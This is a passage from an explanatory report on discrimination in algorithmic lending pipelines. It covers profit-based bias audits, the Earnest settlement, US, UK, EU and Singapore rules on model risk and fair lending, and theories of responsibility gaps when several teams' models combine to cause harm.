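All these tests compare scores, prices or approvals. Another approach is to wait and measure how much the lender earns from each group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, did this for a large, unnamed US online lending platform. They had repayment records for 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and data on another 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They also had every variable the lender used to estimate risk, which outside researchers rarely get, but the lender withheld the risk score itself.

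The idea behind the test comes from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets interest rates that accurately reflect risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. Coots and colleagues measured profit as an annual rate of return, which accounts for the size and timing of repayments.

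| Group | Annual return | Average interest rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | 20.2% | 13.4% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.1% to 20.3% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Men | 8.3% | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Women | 9.1% | 19.6% | 10.5% |

Black borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers on average, but not by enough to make up for their higher default rate. Women defaulted less than men but paid almost the same rates. Coots and colleagues conclude that the algorithm gave Black borrowers and men relatively favourable prices. The advantage is modest, with a difference in return of very roughly $100 over three years on a typical loan of about $8,700 to a Black borrower.

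The researchers checked two other explanations. The first was that lenders may accept lower returns on safer loans, but this lender aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and men, whom it considered riskier. The second was that those borrowers might have been better at shopping around and rejecting bad offers. The pattern remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first loan they requested.

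The more likely cause is an error in the lender's risk estimates. The researchers built their own risk model from the lender's variables, without race or gender, which the lender was not allowed to use. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The lender's prices showed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

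Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model corrected these errors but hardly changed its overall accuracy. The chance that it would rank a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter rose from 66.5% to 66.7%. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Lenders can't legally use this correction. Coots and colleagues estimate that it would have lowered Black applicants' approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

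These results call for some caution because borrowers were repaying the loans during the pandemic. If the pandemic hurt Black borrowers' finances more than lenders could have predicted from their applications, the results would look much the same. But Coots and colleagues cite other research that found similar errors in credit scores, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### How a lender can pass one test and fail the other

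A test of profits and a test of approval rates can give opposite results. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 and gets nothing back from borrowers who default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 420 |
| Interest rate | 20% | 25% |
| Default rate | 10% | 15% |
| Average repaid per loan | $1,080 | $1,062.50 |
| Profit | 8.0% | 6.25% |

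The pass-rate ratio is 0.70, so an approval test suggests that the lender disadvantages group B. The profit test suggests that the lender favours group B, because it would have to charge that group about 27% to earn the same 8%. Both calculations are correct, but the approval test measures who gets a loan, while the profit test checks whether the people who got one paid a price that matched their risk.

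An approval test does not account for differences in risk, so the ratio of 0.70 could come from a lender that applies the same standard to everyone. The profit test leaves out the applicants a lender refuses. If this lender turned away half of group B's 420 successful applicants at random, the pass-rate ratio would fall to 0.35, but the profit on the remaining loans would still be about 6.25%. A lender could also set a stricter cut-off for group B and still pass the profit test if it priced its loans accurately.

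Default rates can differ between groups even when a lender treats everyone alike. Suppose it accepts anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most accepted borrowers in group A have a risk of 3% and most in group B have a risk of 8%, group B will default more often under the same rule. Comparing profits avoids much of this problem, because a lender that estimates risk accurately charges riskier borrowers more.

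The profit test can also detect unfairness even when the risk model is accurate. If a lender charged some people more because they were unlikely to shop around, it would earn more from them even if its risk estimates were perfect.

Even so, "favourable" here means only that the price was low for the risk. The rate of return doesn't show whether the loan helped the borrower.

### Which stages each audit covered

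The profit audit starts later in the pipeline than the Upstart tests and continues further.

| Stage | Upstart monitors | Profit audit |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Not covered | Not covered |
| Minimum requirements | Compared the mix of applicants before and after | Not covered |
| Risk score | Tested | Rebuilt from the lender's variables |
| Interest rate | Tested for applicants | Tested for funded loans |
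| Approval | Tested | Not tested |
| Repayment | Not covered | Tested |

Both audits leave out people who never saw an offer and people who gave up before applying. The profit audit also can't show how refused applicants would have repaid. The Upstart monitors noted the same gap in the model's training data, which came only from approved loans.

Repayment is a final outcome, but it combines the effects of several stages. If a lender chased late payments from women more aggressively than from men, it might earn more from women even if its prices were fair. An auditor who saw only the returns might wrongly blame the pricing model.

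Both audits also had to estimate race, and Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates can make racial gaps look considerably smaller than they are.

After three years of testing, Upstart, its monitors and the two advocacy groups involved jointly recommended that lenders look for discrimination risks throughout the life of a loan, including the marketing that determines who applies. Relman Colfax had not examined Upstart's marketing.

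### Disputes about a rule or an input

In some of the best-documented disputes, the problem was a rule applied before the model or a figure that someone else calculated. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

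The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes a process with three stages: an initial screen, a quick score and a full risk score. Until June 2023, the initial screen automatically rejected anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder, before they could submit a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this rule risked discriminating by national origin. A fairness test of the risk score would not have revealed this, because the rejected applicants never received a risk score.

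The attorney general also alleged that one input to Earnest's model for refinancing student loans penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until September 2017, the model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, as published by the US Department of Education. Two people with the same income and payment history could get different scores because other students at one applicant's college had defaulted more often.

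The allegations also describe how faults could spread from one model to the next. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations without a written policy on when to do so. The attorney general alleged that Earnest later designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the new model could have learned from inconsistent human judgments as well as from the disputed input.

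Upstart's monitoring began with a similar dispute. Advocacy groups worried that its use of data on applicants' colleges would disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions, but Upstart contested their findings. The company switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. This corrects only the input, and Relman Colfax did not test how much it affected the results.

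The Earnest settlement requires the company to test its automatic rejection rules every year as well as its models, keep an inventory of both, and put a named person in charge of the rules. Earnest must also check the decisions of any human underwriters annually. These tests are separate, and the settlement doesn't expressly require Earnest to compare how many people in each group get from the initial screen to a loan. Earnest would have much of the data for such a comparison, because it must record each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used the prediction, the decision and the price. For people rejected at the initial screen, the settlement requires Earnest only to keep "data related to" its rejection rules, which may not be enough to count these people by group.

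## Do the rules apply to the model, the system or the outcome?

The Earnest settlement requires separate tests of models, rules and underwriters, but it binds only one company. The general rules for lenders apply to different things. Bank supervisors write mainly about single models, the EU regulates AI systems, and discrimination and consumer law deal with what happens to customers, so the same pipeline can satisfy one set of rules and break another.

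### Single models in the US guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank supervisors replaced the model risk guidance that had shaped how US banks test their models since 2011. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. Most of it covers how to develop, validate and monitor a single model. Validation means checking whether the model's design is sound and whether its outputs match what later happens.

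The guidance also describes assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate" as sound practice, and traces aggregate risk to interactions among models and to shared assumptions, data and methods. The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, made the same point in nearly the same words. Neither document explains how to measure aggregate risk. Ana's bank could only note in its model inventory that approvals, prices and limits all depend on one bureau score, but it would be more useful to estimate how much all three would change if the score were wrong for applicants with thin files.

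According to a passage on reuse, a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. A validator who followed this advice would have good reason to ask why a credit model was using the money-laundering score, built from nationality and birthplace, to help set credit lines.

SR 26-2 defines model risk more narrowly than its predecessor, SR 11-7. The older definition referred to adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation, whereas the new one refers to "adverse financial consequences". Maya's card debt was profitable for her bank, so a model that accurately predicted years of interest payments would pose little model risk under this definition. Unfair treatment counts only if it eventually costs the bank money, for example through a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers.

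The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Yet such rules often connect the models. In the case of Ben and Carla, both models would belong in the bank's inventory, but the unfairness came from a rule that the card offer always wins the message slot. That rule uses no statistics and probably falls outside the guidance. Earnest's alleged rejection of everyone without citizenship or a green card would fall outside it too.

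Cut-offs are less clear. A cut-off based on a loss forecast arguably has a theory behind it, while one that an executive picks to reduce lending may not. Either kind can change who gets a loan without any change to a model. A stricter cut-off can lower the pass-rate ratio, as in the Upstart example, but a validator who rechecked the score would find it as accurate as before.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that uses a group of language-model agents to review its loan files must therefore rely on its general risk practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request collects views and imposes no duties, so new guidance would still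 take some time even if the request came promptly. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its appendix on compliance issues.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't apply directly to a lender that isn't a banking organisation, though its principles extend to models that a bank buys from such a company.

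### The UK's approach to rules and dependencies

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, set out its own principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. These principles go further than SR 26-2 in ways that matter for a pipeline.

The PRA expects firms to use their model inventories to identify how models depend on one another. If a complex rule materially affects business decisions, firms should consider managing it like a model even if it doesn't meet the definition of one. The PRA also includes breaches of law and reputational damage among the possible consequences of model risk, so a discriminatory result can count as one before the bank loses any money.

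The British wording would probably cover a complicated set of cut-offs that combines two credit scores, but it might miss the rule that gives card offers priority, which is simple but affects many customers. SS1/23 also applies only to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold, so it leaves out many smaller lenders. And because the PRA's main concern is whether banks are sound, a firm could map its dependencies very well without ever counting how many people in each group get a loan.

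### What counts as a system in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A single scorecard can meet this definition, so the term doesn't necessarily refer to a lender's whole pipeline. Five models that a lender buys from five companies would usually be five systems, each with its own provider and intended purpose.

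The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people from the definition of AI. It is less clear whether a traditional scorecard counts as an AI system. Many scorecards use logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition suggest that some uses of it fall outside the Act. A lender with a traditional scorecard may therefore argue that it has no AI system, even if its customers face the same decisions as those of a lender with a newer scorecard.

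The strictest duties for lenders apply to high-risk systems. These include systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The table compares how the US guidance and the EU Act's high-risk list would treat the parts of Ana's application.

| Part of the application | US model risk guidance | High-risk under the EU AI Act? |
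|---|---|---|
| Marketing model | Covered | No |
| Matching her face to her passport | Covered | No, if it only confirms who she is |
| Fraud model | Covered | No, because of the exception |
| Credit score | Covered | Yes |
| Cut-off | Covered only if a theory lies behind it | Only as part of a larger AI system |
| Human reviewer | Not a model | Not an AI system |
| Pricing model | Covered | Only if it evaluates creditworthiness |
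| Language-model agent that summarises her file | Excluded | Depends on its intended purpose |

The fraud exception leaves a gap, because a fraud screen can pass its own fairness test and still turn away more of one group's good borrowers. The duties specific to high-risk systems would all start with the credit model, after the fraud screen had rejected those borrowers. The exception is understandable, since strict transparency duties could help criminals avoid detection, but a genuine applicant rejected by the fraud screen still loses the loan, just as she would if the credit model had rejected her.

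Some of the Act's duties extend beyond the single system. A provider must document how a high-risk system interacts with other software, including other AI systems. Where relevant, it must also analyse these interactions when it monitors the system after launch. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. A scorecard that a bank rebuilds every two years from its past approvals may not fall under this last duty, although its biased outputs can also feed into later decisions.

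The Act's closest equivalent to a pipeline review is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before a lender first uses a high-risk credit system, it must describe the process the system will be used in, the people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them and what it will do if that harm occurs. The lender could include an end-to-end test, but the Act does not expressly require one, so the lender could instead describe its process in a few paragraphs without giving any pass rates.

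The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The delay was meant to allow time for technical standards that providers could follow, but those standards also tend to deal with one system at a time.

### Why a good final result may not be a defence

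US disparate impact law starts with outcomes for people, but a claim normally has to connect those outcomes to a particular practice. Under the framework courts developed for employment, the plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately affects a protected group. The employer can then justify the practice as a business necessity, but can still lose if a less discriminatory practice would have served the same need.

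In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court had to decide whether to judge a single stage of a promotion process or the whole process. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam and then chose among those who had passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

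An end-to-end test would have shown Black candidates doing better than white ones. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that this did not defeat a claim by Black candidates who had failed the exam. The majority reasoned that the statute protects individuals, and that a person excluded by an unjustified exam gains nothing when the employer promotes another member of the same group. The dissenting judges replied that disparate impact is inherently a claim about groups, so the result for the group as a whole should count.

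The same disagreement applies to lending pipelines. The majority's view explains why a lender shouldn't try to correct a faulty fraud screen by approving more people from the same group later, since those approvals go to different people from the ones the screen rejected. The dissent is more accurate about the evidence, because one candidate's failure doesn't show how the exam affects a group.

In the opposite case, each stage of a pipeline looks acceptable but the combined result does not. Congress addressed this problem in employment law in 1991, when it required a person suing an employer to show that each particular practice they challenge has a disparate impact. A court may treat the whole decision process as one practice only if its parts "are not capable of separation for analysis".

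Suppose the same rule applied to the three-stage lender with an overall ratio of 0.77. If its records gave a pass rate for each stage, the stages could be separated, and an applicant would have to challenge them one by one. She could probably still challenge credit approval, because a gap between 60% and 52% among about 19,000 people is far too large to be chance. But a pipeline with ten stages, each with a ratio of 0.97, would have an overall ratio of about 0.74, and a court might consider each gap too small to matter. The exception would help an applicant only if the lender's records were too poor to tell the stages apart. A lender that followed the earlier advice to log every stage could find and repair the gap, but it would also make the process harder to challenge as a whole.

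### The effects test after July 2026

Until recently, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applied this employment law to credit as the "effects test". *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule the CFPB published on 22 April, removed the test with effect from 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral criterion breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

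The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes whose text refers to the consequences of actions, and the CFPB argues that the credit statute contains no such language. It also argues that liability for unintended effects could push lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, which the statute is meant to prevent. The CFPB accepts that reports from both houses of Congress support the effects test, but it gives more weight to the statute's wording than to its legislative history. According to the Senate's report, courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices".

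The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disagrees. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that regulators of both parties accepted the effects test for fifty years, and that Congress amended the Act several times without removing it. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal also opposed it, though that doesn't determine what the statute means. The CFPB's textual argument is serious, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The courts will decide it, and they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

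The new requirement of intent matters more for systems of models than for a single human decision, because in most of the examples so far no one intended the result. The money-laundering team used birthplace for a lawful purpose, and the credit team never saw birthplace at all. As the CFPB now reads the Act, the resulting credit lines would be lawful unless someone reused the score to disadvantage people born abroad. A firm that deliberately filled customers' message slots to keep a better offer from one group would still violate the Act, but someone would have to prove that purpose, and logs of model outputs seldom record it.

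The change also affects model risk under SR 26-2. Suppose a bank thinks a gap in its approval rates creates a 5% chance of a $20 million judgment, which is an expected loss of $1 million. If the law no longer allows the claim, that expected loss falls to zero, even though the approval rates are the same. A bank that manages only financial consequences then has less reason to look for the gap.

The rule also weakens protection at the start of the pipeline. Regulation B has long banned lenders from discouraging people, on a prohibited basis, from applying. Its official commentary used to cover "acts or practices", which could include where a lender advertised. The new version covers only statements and images, and adds that encouraging one group does not count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. A marketing model that sends most of its letters to group A would therefore be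 hard to challenge as discouragement. The Act's protections now apply mostly to applicants, although the gap between groups can be wider among the people a lender considered for a mailing.

A lender that wants to make up for such a gap also has fewer options. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders extend credit to groups that would otherwise be shut out. Under the new rule, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

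### Lawsuits and the other routes to a claim

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Two advocacy organisations and two companies that help lenders comply with fair lending law filed the first in Washington on 27 May, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect while the case continued. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides have agreed to seek a ruling without a trial. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Their complaint covers all three changes, including the one on discouragement.

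Other federal agencies have also reduced enforcement. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. Private people keep the rights that a statute gives them even when agencies choose not to bring cases.

Home loans are the main example. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes, allows disparate-impact claims. The US housing department, HUD (2026), adopted detailed regulations on such claims in 2013 and proposed repealing them in January 2026, but NCLC notes that the Court's ruling rests on the statute and would survive a repeal. The same bank may therefore face an effects-based claim over its mortgages but not, under federal law, over its credit cards, even if one score feeds both. The ruling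 also set limits that matter for pipelines. A plaintiff must point to a policy, or several, that caused the difference in outcomes, because a statistical difference alone is not enough.

State law fills part of the gap for cards and personal loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. In September, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general had promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending. But the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues, much as the CFPB does, that the rule pushes lenders to base decisions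 on race, which federal law forbids.

A national lender therefore can't safely stop testing for disparate impact. Although it could in theory test only in the states that require it, its models usually serve the whole country, so a search for a less discriminatory model on behalf of customers in New Jersey would probably change the model for everyone.

### Customer outcomes under the UK Consumer Duty

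In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty applies to outcomes, regardless of which practice caused them. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and has covered products on sale since July 2023 and older products since July 2024. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. These obligations cover product design, price, communications and customer support, so they apply whether a harm comes from a model, a written rule or a member of staff.

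In Maya's case, component and fairness tests would find nothing wrong, but under the Duty it matters whether the bank could foresee her years of debt. Given its own underwriting model's prediction, the bank would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable, though it could argue that it explained the costs clearly and that Maya was free to pay more.

Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get, check whether some groups do worse than others, and report to their boards at least once a year. These duties come closer to requiring an end-to-end test than any of the model rules do. One example of a possible breach in the FCA's guidance is using an algorithm that builds in bias and leads to worse results for some groups, unless the firm can justify the difference objectively.

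The Duty's weakness is that it sets no numerical measure of a "good" outcome. One bank might count a loan as a good outcome if the customer repays it, while another might also consider whether she had to borrow elsewhere to do so. The Duty doesn't entitle anyone to credit, and a firm may find it easier to monitor its customers than the people it turned away. The Equality Act 2010 may offer rejected applicants more protection. It bans indirect discrimination, but the test applies to a single "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

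Customers cannot sue a firm simply for breaching the Duty. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, and the FCA can take action itself. (The duties of individual senior managers belong to the question of who answers for a harm.)

### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires it, but the customer can then give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

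In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. A woman whose loan application had failed had asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, to explain her score and erase wrong data. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated such scores, but kept the weights secret. The court rejected an argument that credit bureaus had been able to make for years, that they only calculated scores and banks made the decisions.

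The Court's reasoning concerns how the two companies' steps combine. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, both companies could follow the law while the customer got no explanation. The bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know the formula, and the bureau wouldn't have to because it hadn't made the decision. The Court closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as the decision, since the score determined the result in practice.

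This works best when one score dominates, as it did in the German case, where a low score almost always meant a refusal. Suppose instead that a bank adds up equally weighted scores from five vendors, and a reviewer looks at the total. The bank might not be drawing strongly on any one score, so each vendor could plausibly say that it hadn't made a decision. If the reviewer nearly always follows the total, the bank's own sum could count as the automated decision, and the bank would be responsible for it. The ruling also leaves unclear how strongly a bank must draw on a score for it to count as a decision. A score that decides 95 refusals in 100 surely qualifies, but one that decides 50 might not.

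A second ruling, in case C-203/22, dealt with what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the details are trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

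That kind of explanation suits a single score, but it can mislead in a pipeline. Suppose a bureau tells Ana that without one missed phone bill her score would have been 640, above the bank's cut-off of 620. This is true, and she might spend months getting the entry corrected. But the bank also requires an income of at least €20,000, and she earns €18,000, so she would still have been refused. Explaining the loan decision would require removing the missed bill from every model and rule that uses it, then reporting whether she would get the loan.

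Later EU legislation moves in this direction. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to learn the main elements of the decision and what role the AI system played in making it. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, even if the machine didn't decide alone. The customer can ask for a clear explanation and a human review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights may still not help a person whom the fraud screen stopped before anyone assessed her creditworthiness.

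### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

Singapore was earlier than most to focus its guidance on decisions. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data analytics. Under these principles, decisions that firms make with these tools should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups without justification. This wording would cover a pipeline as well as a single model, but the principles are voluntary.

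In November 2025 MAS proposed broader guidelines on managing AI risk, which also cover generative AI and agents. Firms would identify where they use AI, keep an inventory, and judge each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The reliance criterion resembles the question in the SCHUFA case. Applying it would lead a bank to ask how often staff depart from a score, and so to examine how the model and the staff work together. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

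The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is concerned with a much larger unit, the financial system as a whole. Its 2024 report on AI warned that many firms might depend on a few suppliers, and that similar models might lead them to act alike in a crisis. The FSB has since worked on sound practices for firms that adopt AI. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time can't see Nagaraj and Lee's reactions between lenders, but they would show up at the level of the whole system. However, the FSB cannot bind individual lenders, and it looks for threats to financial stability. Stability would not be threatened if every bank refused the same few thousand thin-file applicants.

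### The rules compared

| Rule | Unit judged | Force | Main gap for a pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | One model, plus aggregate risk | No enforceable standard | Simple rules, generative and agentic AI, and harms that cost the bank nothing |
| UK model risk principles (SS1/23) | Models and their dependencies | Supervisory expectation for banks that use their own capital models | Many smaller lenders, and fairness to customers |
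| EU AI Act | One AI system with an intended purpose | Binding law, with high-risk duties originally due in August 2026 and a delay proposed | Fraud and marketing models are not high-risk, and no end-to-end test is expressly required |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under Regulation B | Treatment of an applicant | Binding, with two lawsuits against the 2026 rule | Unintended gaps, and people who never applied |
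| US Fair Housing Act | A policy and its effects | Binding, and private people can sue | Credit cards and personal loans |
| US state discrimination laws | Usually a practice and its effects | Binding, but varies by state | Uneven coverage |
| UK Consumer Duty | Outcomes for the firm's customers | Binding, but customers cannot sue for a breach | No numerical standard and no right to credit |
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA ruling | An automated decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Binding | Several scores that each have a modest influence |
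| Singapore's 2018 principles | Decisions made with AI or data analytics | Voluntary | No required test |
| FSB reports | The financial system | Not binding on firms | Harms too small to threaten stability |

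## Who answers for a harm when every model owner met the standard?

A regulator can order a bank to repair a harm without deciding who inside the bank should have prevented it. Suppose a bank gets 20,000 loan applications a year, 1,000 of them from people who recently moved to the country. Three teams handle the applications.

| Team | What its model or rule does | The team's standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
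| Fraud | Sends most applicants with less than a year at their address for a manual check | Wrongly refuse fewer than 1% of genuine applicants | Refuses none, because it only refers them |
| Operations | Puts the manual checks in order of expected revenue | Finish 95% of all applications within 30 days | 95.7% |
| Credit | Scores finished applications, and closes any still open after 30 days because the data is out of date | Approve good borrowers at equal rates among the people it scores | Equal rates |

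The fraud model refers 900 of the 1,000 recent arrivals and 1,900 other applicants. Recent arrivals tend to ask for small loans, so their files go to the back of the queue and wait about 40 days on average, compared with 5 days for the other referred files. The credit team's rule then closes 860 of the recent arrivals' files, so only 140 recent arrivals get a decision. Those 860 files are only 4.3% of all applications, so operations still meets its target, and all three teams pass review.

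### Many hands and responsibility gaps

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 paper by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to call any one of them responsible. Software makes responsibility even harder to assign, because people treat bugs as unavoidable, blame the computer, or sell programs while refusing liability for them.

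According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts hold that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew what might follow. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets these conditions, because neither the maker nor the user can fully predict or control what the machine will do.

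An investigator with complete records could work out what each team contributed to the harm, perhaps in an afternoon. That would be enough if the bank had only a problem of many hands, but none of the teams knew enough to see the harm coming. The fraud team didn't know how long its referrals waited, the operations team didn't know who was at the back of its queue, and the credit team saw only that some files had expired.

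All of this holds even if the models are simple and easy to understand. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, distinguish two ways researchers use "responsibility gap". In one, the culprit is something that can't bear responsibility, such as a child, an animal or often an AI system. In the other, which covers the bank's case, the participants could all bear responsibility, but the decision process leaves no single one of them accountable.

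*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which are roughly problems of knowledge and of control. A bank needs both ideas because the remedies differ. A monthly report on closed applications by group would supply the missing knowledge, but it wouldn't give its reader the power to reorder the queue.

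### What each person could have known

One position is that responsibility stays with individuals, and that we stop looking for them too soon. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, uses the ordinary criteria, under which a person is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped cause it and she acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. He thinks these criteria apply more widely within organisations than people assume.

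First, describing the outcome more narrowly often reveals someone who caused it. No one person at the bank shut out recent arrivals, but the head of operations approved a queue in which some files could wait past the deadline, without asking whose they were. Second, an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact failure. Some faults are so common in organisations that any competent manager should guard against them. A manager who has run a queue sorted by revenue should know that it always leaves somebody last.

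But these faults look small beside the harm. Three managers each made an oversight that many of their colleagues would have made, and 860 people lost the chance of a loan. Thompson accepts that the harm can exceed the sum of the blame, even after everyone has been given their fair share.

He proposes what he calls "prospective design responsibility". Under this approach, investigators separate individual mistakes from faults in the structure. The organisation then appoints particular people to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if it fails again. He insists that this work needs new posts rather than additions to existing job descriptions, and he admits the irony of adding people to solve the problem of many hands.

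Thompson still wants the investigation to name people, if only to show which jobs need to change. He criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for falling back on phrases such as "information was not shared", which left reformers unable to tell whose role to redesign. A bank's incident report that lists "poor communication between teams" as the cause would have the same fault.

### The bank as a responsible agent

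If the individual faults don't add up to the harm, perhaps the rest belongs to the bank. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit to defend this view. He sets three conditions for holding anything responsible, whether a person or a group:

- it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and act on those judgments
- it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it
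- it has control over the choice.

The bank arguably meets all three, although none of the teams has all the information. Its board sets policies on fair treatment and can enforce them. Its systems hold the records of referrals, waiting times and closures, so the bank could have found the pattern. It could also have changed any of the three steps.

List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but nobody faced legal responsibility in proportion to the deaths. In List's view, the company itself could have been the missing responsible party.

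But he warns that the existence of undesirable gaps in responsibility doesn't prove that there is a responsible group to fill them. When a crowd of pedestrians stampedes through nobody's fault, there may be no responsibility to assign, and the crowd is too loose a collection to be an agent. The same seems true of a market. If two hundred independent lenders all turn away Ana because her file is thin, the lenders as a group are probably not a responsible agent, even though each lender may be one.

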